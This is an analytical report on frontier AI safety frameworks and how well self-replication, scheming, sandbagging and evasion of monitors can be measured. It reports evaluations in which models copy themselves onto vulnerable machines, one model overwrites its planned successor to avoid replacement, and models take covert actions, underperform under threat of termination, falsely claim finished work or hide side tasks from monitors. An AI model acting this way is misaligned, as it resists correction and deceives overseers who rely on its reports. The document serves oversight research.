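A commitment needs a threshold for when it applies, but the threshold doesn't have to be a precise test. OpenAI describes the thresholds for its tracked categories in words, calls its warning scores "indicative", and leaves the Safety Advisory Group to weigh all the evidence. As ailabwatch points out, the High threshold for biology doesn't make clear whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices to create a known threat or all of them, and the High threshold for cybersecurity "sounds pretty vague". If OpenAI can work with thresholds this loose for pathogens and hacking, it could write one for replication.

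A clear test also doesn't ensure that a developer keeps its word. According to ailabwatch, OpenAI ignored commitments in the beta to have independent third parties audit its risk scorecards and to test versions of its models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. Anyone with access could have checked whether OpenAI had done either. Precise commitments are worth having because outsiders can see when a company breaks them, but executives may find them, like vague ones, easy to neglect.

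The claim that no adequate test exists is stronger, at least for scheming and sandbagging. But the lack of a test is a limit of researchers' tools and doesn't indicate how large the danger is. For example, OpenAI has trouble evaluating nuclear risk partly because the necessary information is secret, but that secrecy doesn't make nuclear weapons less dangerous than computer viruses.

Sandbagging is dangerous partly because it makes a model's abilities hard to measure, so a rule that waits for a trustworthy test would give the least protection against the models that are best at spoiling tests. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it is prepared to act without a good measurement by assuming a conservative upper bound on a sandbagging model's ability.

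### Harms that nobody has described

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the most detailed objection to the criteria in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thinks that defending only against moves one can lay out in detail is "doomed", especially for autonomy. OpenAI lists the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm, matches each with safeguards, and then measures how well the safeguards work. Mowshowitz accepts that this can work for models whose actions people can anticipate. But once a model knows more than its overseers or is smarter than they are, he expects it to find a way to cause harm that isn't on the list.

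Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to track the research categories using qualitative judgement, and to treat a model as High if it suspects the model might be. He also wants it to write down High and Critical thresholds for each category, even if it can't yet measure them. For replication, he would bring back the 2023 wording as the Critical threshold and define High as the same ability in a model that has been told explicitly which approaches to use. He would accept, for now, an evaluation in which testers try as hard as they can to make the model replicate, if that is the only one available.

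ailabwatch thought OpenAI was right to drop unknown unknowns from its framework, while Mowshowitz says the whole point of including them was to cover dangers without having to identify them first. A threshold for an unidentified danger gives nobody anything to test or do, but some precautions work against dangers that nobody has listed. Isolating a model from the internet, for example, limits what it can do even if nobody has predicted how it might cause harm.

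However, OpenAI described replication in 2023 and again in 2025, so it is not an unknown unknown, and a defender of the old threshold doesn't need to claim that unlisted harms matter most. Mowshowitz's rule that any suspicion counts as High is harder to defend as it stands. Developers can seldom rule out a dangerous ability completely, as Anthropic found with AI research, so the rule could classify every new model as High. It would need a standard for how much suspicion is enough.

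Mowshowitz also questions the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He agrees that a company has less reason to track a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But he argues that a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of dealing with it, so a harm that looks reversible might not be.

Similarly, replication may do little damage by itself, but it can prevent people from remedying other harms. This answers much of the argument that copying alone is harmless. If a model is running a fraud from its developer's servers, the developer can end the fraud by switching the model off, but it probably can't if hundreds of copies are running on rented servers in several countries.

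### Is self-improvement easier to measure than replication?

OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement but not replication, so under its own criteria self-improvement should be easier to measure. Its thresholds make this doubtful. A model reaches High when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. To measure this directly, OpenAI would have to estimate how much its staff would have achieved without the model, even though their projects, colleagues and other tools have changed since 2024.

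Mowshowitz finds it odd that OpenAI didn't express the threshold as a percentage increase in the speed of research. He also asks why the comparison starts in 2024. He thought models in April 2025 were already very close to the threshold when compared against a 2021 baseline.

OpenAI gives no test for the "superhuman research-scientist agent" that would meet its Critical threshold. It can measure the alternative criterion, a sustained fivefold speed-up in model improvement (for example, a generation every four weeks), only after the fact. Mowshowitz calculates that at least three generations would pass before OpenAI knew it had reached the threshold, and probably four, because each new model would speed up work on the next. He notes that this criterion is only meant as a backstop, but thinks it would come far too late to be useful.

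Parts of replication are much easier to score. A tester can watch whether a model opens an account, pays for a server, installs a working copy of itself and restarts the copy when someone stops it. Nobody can safely test whether the copies would survive for months on the open internet while people tried to shut them down. Self-improvement is easier to study in one respect, because OpenAI can observe its own research every day and gather evidence without running a dangerous experiment. Each risk has some parts that are easy to measure and one important part that isn't. The difference seems too small to justify a halt to development for self-improvement and no threshold at all for replication.

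OpenAI's explanation for treating self-improvement differently from replication doesn't rest on measurement. OpenAI wrote that self-improvement poses a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk", namely a rapid, "hard-to-track" acceleration in capabilities that could cause severe, hard-to-predict harms. These are good reasons to worry about self-improvement, but they don't explain why it should take priority over replication if the test is whether a risk has measurable signs and a definite route to harm. Like replication, self-improvement harms nobody directly. OpenAI tracks it because it could make every other risk harder to manage, and the same is true of a model that its developer can't switch off.

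OpenAI could make its treatment consistent by moving self-improvement to the research categories, but that would remove the only tracked category whose stated purpose includes keeping AI under human control. OpenAI would do better to give replication a threshold described in words, like the one for self-improvement, and require people to judge whether a model has reached it.

### What a research category promises

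Defenders of the change can reply that OpenAI still commits to studying these risks. For each research category, it commits to developing the threat model, improving measurement science, building rigorous tests, and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether the evidence justifies changing OpenAI's practices or the framework. OpenAI made no such provisions for persuasion when it removed that category from the framework. ailabwatch, which harshly criticized much of version 2, thought that adding the research categories seemed good.

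The reply would be stronger if OpenAI had said when the tests should be ready, how much it will spend on them, or what result would oblige it to start tracking a risk. ailabwatch was unsure whether OpenAI would measure these capabilities at all, and noted that it had promised to publish test results only for the tracked categories. The beta at least required a rating for autonomy as a whole. Mowshowitz regrets the loss of its Low and Medium levels, which let outsiders follow a model's progress long before it became dangerous. OpenAI removed them because they didn't affect its operational decisions.

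However good a model becomes at replicating itself, the safeguards don't apply until the risk becomes a tracked category. That requires a mature threat model, which depends on research that OpenAI schedules for itself. By early November 2026, more than 18 months after version 2 came out, none of the research categories had become a tracked category, although OpenAI's models had advanced a great deal. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

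### The reception in April 2025

Experts were divided over version 2 of OpenAI's framework when it came out. Goldman and Kahn reported that several praised the company for publishing it voluntarily, making its categories clearer, and putting more emphasis on replication and the evasion of safeguards. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was happy overall that the company had updated the framework, but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models.

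Reactions were divided partly because people compared the new version with different things. Axios described OpenAI as adding new categories for models that could replicate themselves or conceal their abilities. Concealment was a new category, but in the beta, replication had been one way for a model to reach Critical, which could halt its development. Mowshowitz, who reread his analysis of the beta before writing about version 2, thought replication had been demoted. He welcomed the strengthened thresholds for biology and chemistry and OpenAI's openness about its plans, but judged version 2 a step backwards on balance.

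Most of the critics in Goldman and Kahn's article focused on other changes, chiefly the removal of persuasion and a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model. None of those quoted mentioned replication. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, made the comment most relevant to measurability. She found it useful that companies share their thinking, but said it would be troubling if they gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems seemed to be "inching up" on them. Mowshowitz thought this was happening with replication, and pointed to a benchmark from the same week that he read as showing models were close to being able to replicate.

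### What can wait for better tests

A developer can reasonably wait before setting a numerical threshold for replication or sandbagging. Anthropic's threshold for replication lasted only 13 months, and a badly chosen number can give false confidence. But that doesn't mean safeguards have to wait too, and OpenAI doesn't always delay them. It
treats nuclear and radiological risk as a research category with no threshold, yet it builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk questions about weapons, and tests how well the models refuse. It can do this without knowing how much the models would help someone build a bomb.

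OpenAI has since done something similar for models that act on their own. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ties mandatory monitoring to general capability, starting at the level of OpenAI's Sol model, so the requirement doesn't depend on first showing that a model can replicate or sandbag. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

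Even this rule depends on a correct estimate of what a model can do. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running such monitoring on its model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated the model. The safer default is to isolate and monitor any model that can run code or use tools, before anyone has judged how dangerous it is.

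The worry about arbitrary commitments is stronger when the required response is more disruptive. Monitoring adds to the cost of research but lets it continue, whereas a halt could delay it by months, and executives who have to order one on a vague suspicion will probably find a reason not to. Before a developer promises to halt, it should therefore write down which ability would make it stop and how it will decide if its experts can't agree whether a model has that ability. Neither requires a numerical score, and OpenAI already had a usable description of replication in 2023.

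## How well can these risks be measured today?

Researchers can now test most of the skills a model would need to replicate. Testing whether a model is inclined to scheme is much harder, because a scheming model has a reason to behave well while people are watching. Testing whether a model can evade oversight is somewhat easier, since testers can tell it to try. In each case, a clean result means that the model did nothing alarming. That result is more reassuring the more likely it is that a dangerous model would have done something alarming in the same test.

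### Replication

*RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separately tests four abilities a model would need to replicate. The model would have to get hold of its own weights, obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines, and keep its access to them without being brought back under human control. The 20 evaluations include opening a cloud computing account and passing the kind of identity check that banks use. They run in a sandbox, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

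The institute's main measure is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. In its first round of results, the best model had a better than even chance on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. This scoring is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The measure suits a danger that has to happen only once, but outside the sandbox a model's first failed attempt might alert someone who could stop the model.

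Scores have risen quickly from one generation of models to the next. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, but they struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access.

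A low score supports the claim that a model is safe, since a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model can replicate, because it could still fail at some step of the full sequence. If a model has an 80% chance at each of four steps, and the steps are independent, it completes all four only 41% of the time. The institute doesn't claim that a model that passes every component test could carry out the whole sequence undetected, and it thought the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

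Low scores need checking too. Some models reported finishing tasks they had not begun, and others identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue. A developer who treated these failures as a lack of ability would underestimate the model.

*RepliBench* did not test the whole process, and *SOCK* (2025), which proposed another replication benchmark, found that no standardised one existed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether an agent could, when instructed, break into a second machine on an isolated network, copy a model onto it, and start that model running. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

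| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

These rates exclude runs where the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all runs. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but it means the 33% does not estimate how often the model would go along with such an instruction.

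The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied an open model, Qwen. Their results show that they could install a model on a hacked machine, but not that they could get their own weights out of Anthropic or OpenAI. A small Qwen model copied its own weights in 33% of runs. In a longer demonstration, it started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction.

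The targets were easy, each with a single flaw and no further defences. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports the researchers' caution that they told the agents which machines to attack, whereas a rogue agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough chips by itself. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about a model spreading on its own. Criminal use may well be the more likely danger today, but that concerns who would start the process, not whether the model could carry it out.

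A replication threshold could rest on these tests if it described what they measure, such as whether a model can, when instructed, spread across weakly defended machines and produce copies that make further copies. A developer can rule this out for a weak model and demonstrate it for a strong one. But a freely available model small enough to run on a single chip had already done it by May 2026. A threshold this low would apply to nearly every new frontier model, so it could sensibly trigger isolation and harder tests but not a halt to development.

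Anyone applying a higher threshold, closer to OpenAI's 2023 wording about surviving "in the wild", would have to rely on judgement, because neither study tested survival on the open internet.

### Scheming

To test for scheming, testers put a model in a constructed situation where deceiving someone would help it reach a goal, and count how often it deceives. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that has run such tests on OpenAI's and Meta's models, counts "covert actions", in which a model strategically misrepresents, omits or conceals information.

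In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo tried to train two models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes how they taught the models to read and reason about a written anti-scheming policy before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But rare, serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that greater situational awareness might have distorted the results. If the models had become better at recognising tests, they would have scored well whether or not they had become more honest, so the improvement may not carry over to real use.

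Other evidence supports this worry. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that almost never misbehaved in evaluations. Internal analysis showed that the model often recognised them as evaluations, and when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more. The size of the increase is only a rough guide, since interfering with a model's internal activity can change its behaviour in other ways too. Still, at least some of the good behaviour seems to have depended on the model knowing it was being tested.

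Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A developer therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that every score makes the model look safer than it is.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of the problem. If a model's behaviour can depend on anything that distinguishes tests from real use, no finite set of those tests can establish that it is aligned. For example, a model that is always honest and one that is honest only when a task looks like a test will give the same answers in every test that looks like one, so running more such tests can't distinguish them. The second model may be deliberately deceptive, or it may have picked up a habit from test-like prompts in training, but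 the test results would be the same in either case.

By this argument, developers' only remedy is to make tests that a model can't tell apart from ordinary work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) moves in this direction by testing whether frontier models sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. Labs already use models for this kind of work, so the setting is less contrived than a crisis in which the model is about to be replaced.

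Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* shows how far ordinary tests are from that standard. When researchers asked Muse Spark whether a task came from a safety or alignment evaluation, it correctly identified 33% of the chemical and biological tasks but 66% of the loss-of-control tasks. It often mentioned artificial setups and "contrived crisis scenarios" as the giveaway. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 98% of the loss-of-control tasks. (GPT-5.4 identified only 32%, fewer than in the other areas, so this isn't true of every model.)

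Apollo also tested Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark took covert actions in 8% of runs on average, and in 30% of runs where it was given an impossible coding task and could falsely claim to have finished. Apollo said it was hard to tell how far such results reflected "genuine alignment versus strategic evaluation gaming". Meta then analysed 20 evaluations and found evidence that awareness had changed the model's behaviour in three, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to release it.

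*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested. This was probably the right decision, but it means a developer whose framework requires an outside assessment might not get one for the models where it matters most.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour, because it shows that the model will act that way under at least some conditions. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Muse Spark learned from company messages that its goal conflicted with the company's and that it would be replaced by a successor. The successor was already running on a server that Muse Spark could reach. When strongly told to achieve its goal, Muse Spark often copied itself to that server and replaced the successor. Meta published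 this result but didn't use it directly in its risk assessment, because the scenario was simple and artificial and had no realistic monitoring. The objection is fair, but Meta should apply it equally when a model behaves well in such scenarios.

Meta's own test for sandbagging used questions about chemistry and biology. Researchers warned Muse Spark that the test would affect its future, and in the strongest warning said they had terminated earlier versions for showing worrying expertise. They didn't ask it to underperform. Under the most pressure, its accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average, but the drop was statistically significant in only two of the six question sets. Its score on general knowledge questions didn't change. It reasoned about hiding or limiting its abilities in 2% of responses under the least pressure and 15% under the most.

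The UK AI Security Institute had earlier searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. This is compatible with Meta's finding, since the institute was reviewing past test runs and Meta was deliberately trying to provoke the behaviour. A developer that only reviews its ordinary test logs could miss the behaviour.

### What a clean result is worth

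An invented example shows how much awareness matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model would scheme in real use. Its test catches 60% of models that would scheme and clears 90% of those that wouldn't, and the new model passes.

A dangerous model had a 40% chance of passing and a safe one had a 90% chance. By Bayes' rule, which combines the developer's earlier estimate with the test result, the chance that the model is dangerous is now:

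(0.05 × 0.40) ÷ (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.020 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

So the test has cut the risk by more than half. Now suppose that dangerous models often recognise the test and behave well, so it catches only 20% of them. A dangerous model then has an 80% chance of passing:

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.040 ÷ 0.895 ≈ 4.5%

The developer has learned almost nothing, although the model's test report is the same as before. If the test caught only 10% of dangerous models, a pass would provide no information about whether a model is dangerous, because the test also flags 10% of safe ones. If it caught fewer than 10%, a pass would be slight evidence that the model is dangerous.

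To bring the risk below 1% with a single pass, the developer would need a test that catches about 83% of dangerous models. It could instead run two tests. If each catches 60% of dangerous models and their errors are unrelated, passing both brings the risk down to about 1%. But a model that recognises one artificial scenario will probably recognise the next, and then the second pass lowers the risk very little.

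A failed test is also hard to interpret. When the test catches 60% of dangerous models, a model that fails it has only a 24% chance of being dangerous, because safe models are much more common. If a developer had promised to halt after any failure, about three in four of its halts would therefore be for safe models. Some people would accept those halts for protection against a catastrophe.

A real developer is in a worse position than this, because it doesn't know its test's detection rate. To measure the rate, it would need models it already knew were scheming, and it has none. Researchers instead instruct or train models to misbehave and see whether the test catches them. Meta acknowledges that this is very different from the case it worries about, in which a model acquires its own aims during training.

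Current tests therefore can't support a scheming threshold that lets a developer relax its safeguards after a clean result. They could still support a rule that requires the developer to investigate and tighten its safeguards if a model deceives its testers or copies itself, and otherwise to keep them in place.

### Evading oversight

Testers can measure this ability without knowing whether a model already has hidden aims, because they can give it a hidden aim for the test. Meta used SHADE-Arena, a set of 26 challenges. In each one, a model has a main task and is told to complete a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, which is another AI model. The model succeeds if it completes both tasks and the monitor doesn't flag it. The last column of the table is calculated from Meta's figures.

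| Model | Completed both tasks | Completed both without the monitor flagging it | Share of completed runs that escaped the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 36.2% | 8.8% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.3% | 9.2% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.3% | 6.5% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.8% | Too few runs to say |

Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.6 have about the same final score, but Opus completed both tasks about half as often and, when it did, escaped the monitor about twice as often. The runs that Opus completed may have been ones where the side task was harder to spot, so the last column may not measure only stealth. Even so, a low final score can mean that a model is bad at hiding or that it seldom completes both tasks. GPT-5.4 almost never completed the side task even without a monitor. Meta says that in a similar set of tests, Opus and other models often refused to pursue the second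 task.

Refusals are welcome in ordinary use, but a developer learns little from them about what the model could do if it stopped refusing. To measure that, the developer should test a version that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does for misuse.

Meta treats a 60% success rate with monitoring as an indication that a model can substantially bypass oversight. This threshold is far too high, because a model that escaped its monitor half the time would fall below it. Meta's thresholds don't automatically decide how it classifies a model, and Muse Spark was well below this one, so the choice of threshold made no difference in April. It will matter more with stronger models.

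Muse Spark's success rate also depended on what the monitor could see, falling from 8.8% to under 2% when the monitor could read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions and answers. This is a strong argument for monitoring the reasoning, but it also means the measurement depends on models continuing to write their reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute expects that models may come to do more complicated things while writing down fewer of the steps.

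Evidence on detecting sandbagging supports the same conclusion. When Meta told Muse Spark to do badly on chemistry and biology questions, its accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points while its general knowledge score barely changed. A simple monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 91% to 94% of the cases of successful sandbagging, with false alarms in less than 5% of the others, even though researchers had told the model not to mention the plan to underperform.

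The UK AI Security Institute got less encouraging results from harder tasks. With small models, monitors that read a model's output became less accurate as the tasks got harder, but probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, stayed accurate. With a larger model on a more complex task that used tools, both methods became less accurate. One possible reason is that models make more honest mistakes on difficult work, and these are hard to distinguish from deliberate ones. Frontier models increasingly do long and difficult work, so Meta's detection rate is probably close to the best case.

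A developer could base a threshold for evading oversight on existing tests if it defined the threshold against the monitoring it actually uses. For example, a model might reach the threshold if it completes hidden tasks unnoticed in more than 5% of runs when instructed to do so and with its refusals removed. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, the monitor or the kind of work the model does. The test measures how well the safeguards hold against a model that is trying to beat them, so it is useful even if nobody can tell whether the model would try on its own. It can mislead if the model deliberately underperforms, so a result below the threshold deserves less trust when testers have seen signs of such sandbagging elsewhere.

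### Research ability as a substitute

Because scheming is so hard to measure, developers often measure something else. Meta judges part of its loss-of-control risk by using benchmarks to assess whether a model could speed up AI research so much that safety testing can't keep pace. Meta's Muse Spark solved 43% of a set of software tasks that would take a professional more than an hour, below the reference score of about 50%. In a set of machine-learning competitions, it won medals 16% of the time, below the reference score of 60%.

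These numbers are clear, but they have their own problems. Claude Opus 4.6 won medals 52% of the time, but when Meta's researchers read its attempts, it seemed to be recalling winning solutions in some of them. Meta also expects models to solve nearly everything in its coding benchmarks soon, at which point the scores will no longer distinguish between models. The tasks are also short and well defined, unlike months of independent research.

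In February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on subjective judgement to place Claude Opus 4.6 below its research threshold. A test can convincingly rule out an ability when a model fails most of the tasks, but once the model succeeds at most of them, someone has to judge how much the remaining failures matter. The people best placed to do so usually work for the company that wants to release the model.

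Developers also need tests that show when a model is approaching the threshold, before it gets there. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold scaling buffer, a safety margin for capability gains between tests. In 2024 the company admitted that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead, and thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

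The replication results show how much can change between two releases. In the test that Air and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 16%. The next model in the table, released three months later, scored 81%. If Anthropic had set a threshold at a 50% success rate, that next model would have crossed it.

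## Do commitments on cyber, AI research and security already cover these risks?

A developer could drop its autonomy commitments without reducing safety if its other commitments always took effect first. The argument that they would is roughly that a model needs hacking skill to break out of its sandbox, get its weights past the company's security, and then survive by taking over computers without their owners' consent. To become much more dangerous, it also has to improve itself, which takes skill at AI research. On this argument, a company with thresholds for hacking and AI research would apply safeguards before the model could do any of this, and strong weight security would contain the model in the meantime.

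Commitments on cyber, AI research and security can cover autonomy and containment risks only if every route to harm requires a skill they track, and the model crosses the threshold for that skill before it can do the harm. Crossing the threshold must also trigger safeguards against the model itself, since safeguards against human thieves and criminals may not stop it.

It is already doubtful that cyber commitments would apply in time to cover replication. Air and colleagues ran tests in which agents copied models between machines that each had one flaw and no further defences. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity concerns attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", so a model could spread between poorly defended servers without meeting it. A model can also meet the threshold by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", a phrase OpenAI doesn't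 define, so a strict reviewer might still rate the model High.

### When OpenAI guards against its own model

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes as ailabwatch, claims that cybersecurity is the only category in version 2 of OpenAI's framework that triggers safeguards against misalignment. If he is right, the overlap argument loses much of its force at OpenAI, because a model could reach High in AI research without OpenAI having to guard against the model's own behaviour. OpenAI lists these requirements at the High level:

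| Category | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external deployment | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Before external deployment | Before large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | None listed | None listed |

The table supports him, but other parts of the framework complicate the claim. OpenAI would require a misalignment report for a High model with long-range autonomy. It also says that "several" of the tracked capabilities pose risks when a model can carry out severe harm by itself, and offers example safeguards for High capability in any of them. It says its approach to Critical models in any category will have to withstand misalignment as well as malicious people.

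Stein-Perlman mentions the first two of these complications in his footnotes. He points out that OpenAI calls the report only a "potential response" and doesn't say which other capabilities pose such risks. He is more careful in his closing summary than in his opening claim, writing that misalignment safeguards are "only clearly triggered by cyber capabilities", which is an accurate reading of the framework.

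He also wonders whether even the cybersecurity requirement applies only to models with long-range autonomy. It probably doesn't, because OpenAI mentions autonomy when it explains the risk but doesn't make it a condition of the requirement. A model that can't work alone would still need the safeguards, but OpenAI could satisfy the requirement by showing that the model can't act autonomously.

Stein-Perlman is too harsh when he writes that OpenAI's research category for undermining safeguards doesn't seem to interact with the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI's listed response is that the case for a High model's safeguards must hold up against any ability or tendency to undermine them that OpenAI discovers. OpenAI also suggests that testers train a deliberately adversarial agent and check that monitors catch it. But this response, too, applies only once the model is High in another category.

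The gap for self-improvement matters most, and Stein-Perlman tentatively wishes that internal use of such models triggered misalignment safeguards. OpenAI treats High in this category mainly as an early warning, by which point it should have made progress on the safety and security work it will need at Critical. That explains the omission but doesn't justify it, because a model as useful as a mid-career research engineer would be working every day on OpenAI's code, some of which trains and tests the next model.

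Google's cybersecurity commitments have a similar gap. Its cyber threshold covers models that help people carry out attacks, and reaching it triggers stronger security for the model's weights. But Google requires other safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". A model that reached the cyber threshold could therefore work inside Google without any safeguard against its own hacking, unless it also reached a threshold for stealth or AI research.

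### Is a model an insider?

Weight security might still contain a model that triggers no capability threshold, depending on which attackers the security is meant to stop.

In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about its ASL-3 Security Standard, the protections it requires for models with certain dangerous capabilities. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers. The amendment widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

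Anthropic gave separate reasons for weapons and for AI research. In its weapons scenario, large numbers of users got access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats the model's refusals) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they made little difference to the risk. The AI research scenarios mostly did not depend on stolen weights and instead involved "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage".

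There is a good case for excluding insiders from the security standard. Protecting weights from a skilled engineer who works on them every day is expensive and slows down everybody else, and a company should spend its security budget on the attacks most likely to lead to disaster. Insiders can also still face other controls. The non-binding plans that Anthropic published in 2024 included research tools that give no direct access to weights. Anyone who did need access would get it temporarily, with a written justification, a colleague's approval and a prompt on a hardware security device. A model couldn't physically respond to that prompt, although it might persuade someone to do so.

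A model with an employee's access resembles a sophisticated insider in that it holds valid credentials, knows the code, and works with people who are used to accepting its output. It is easier to contain than a human insider in some ways, because a company can log everything it does, read some of its reasoning and cut it off from the internet, and because it can't physically carry data out of the building.

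But Anthropic's point about small numbers doesn't apply to models. A company may have only a few employees who could steal weights, and it's unlikely that all of them would want to. The same company may run thousands of copies of one model, and if one copy tends to misbehave in some situation, the others probably do too.

Anthropic's reasoning about AI research also applies here, but it undermines the argument that other commitments already cover these risks. If the main danger is sabotage from inside, security against theft doesn't address it, and the company needs another commitment that does. Anthropic had one in 2025, because the same research threshold required it to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. That commitment made the exclusion reasonable. The exclusion would be much harder to defend at a company that had dropped its misalignment commitments because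 it already had good security.

The other developers' security rules have a similar limitation. Google has added protections against insiders, including dedicated teams and reviews of training data for tampering, at the security level it recommends for dangerous misuse capabilities. For AI research and misalignment, it uses security levels from a framework by the think tank RAND, and admits in a footnote that RAND did not specifically design them for this case. OpenAI says its controls protect against "external and internal adversaries", but the controls it describes are mostly for employees, who get access according to their job and must log in from managed devices. An agent working inside an engineer's logged-in session has already passed those checks.

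### One model under four frameworks

Suppose a company has a model that can work alone for weeks. It is good at obtaining resources, for example by finding paid work and renting servers with the proceeds. It can exploit simple software flaws but falls short of the company's cyber thresholds. It has no weapons expertise, and it is useful but not exceptional in AI research. Hundreds of staff use it to write and review code, including code for safety tests and monitoring.

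OpenAI's framework requires no safeguards if the model is below High in all three tracked categories. If it is High in cybersecurity but below Critical, the requirements on security, misuse and misalignment all apply, but OpenAI doesn't say how much internal use counts as "large-scale". It is also unclear whether the model has long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, because a model that works alone for a month but can't mount something like a cyberattack may not qualify.

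OpenAI's newer practices would do more. If the model is at least as capable as Sol, the monitoring that OpenAI made mandatory in August 2026 would cover its training and evaluations with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. But OpenAI reserves its strictest isolation for its Astra and cyber models and for other cyber-related work, so this model might not get it. The company's legal compliance framework lists loss of control, but *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which introduced it, says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

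Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has no cybersecurity threshold, so whether it covers this model depends on how much the company relies on the model, not on the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers models that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge, if they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. This model probably meets that threshold, though Anthropic doesn't define "moderate".

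Anthropic would then describe the model's abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in a Risk Report. It expects to be able to argue strongly that its models won't commit such sabotage, but doesn't guarantee it, partly because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. Its more demanding plans, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development work, are listed under its threshold for automated research, which this model hasn't reached. If Anthropic uses the model only internally, the report doesn't have to cover it unless Anthropic decides it poses significantly more risk than earlier models.

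A model's ability to work alone or earn money doesn't count towards any of Google's thresholds. A model with these abilities reaches the stealth level only if it can also get round basic oversight. Google would then have to assess the risk and approve the model's high-risk internal work. Google can treat its existing security for such a model as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models.

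Google is also unclear about when it would find out what a model can do. It commits to a full capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, but otherwise manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development. A model might therefore be used inside the company for months before a full assessment was due.

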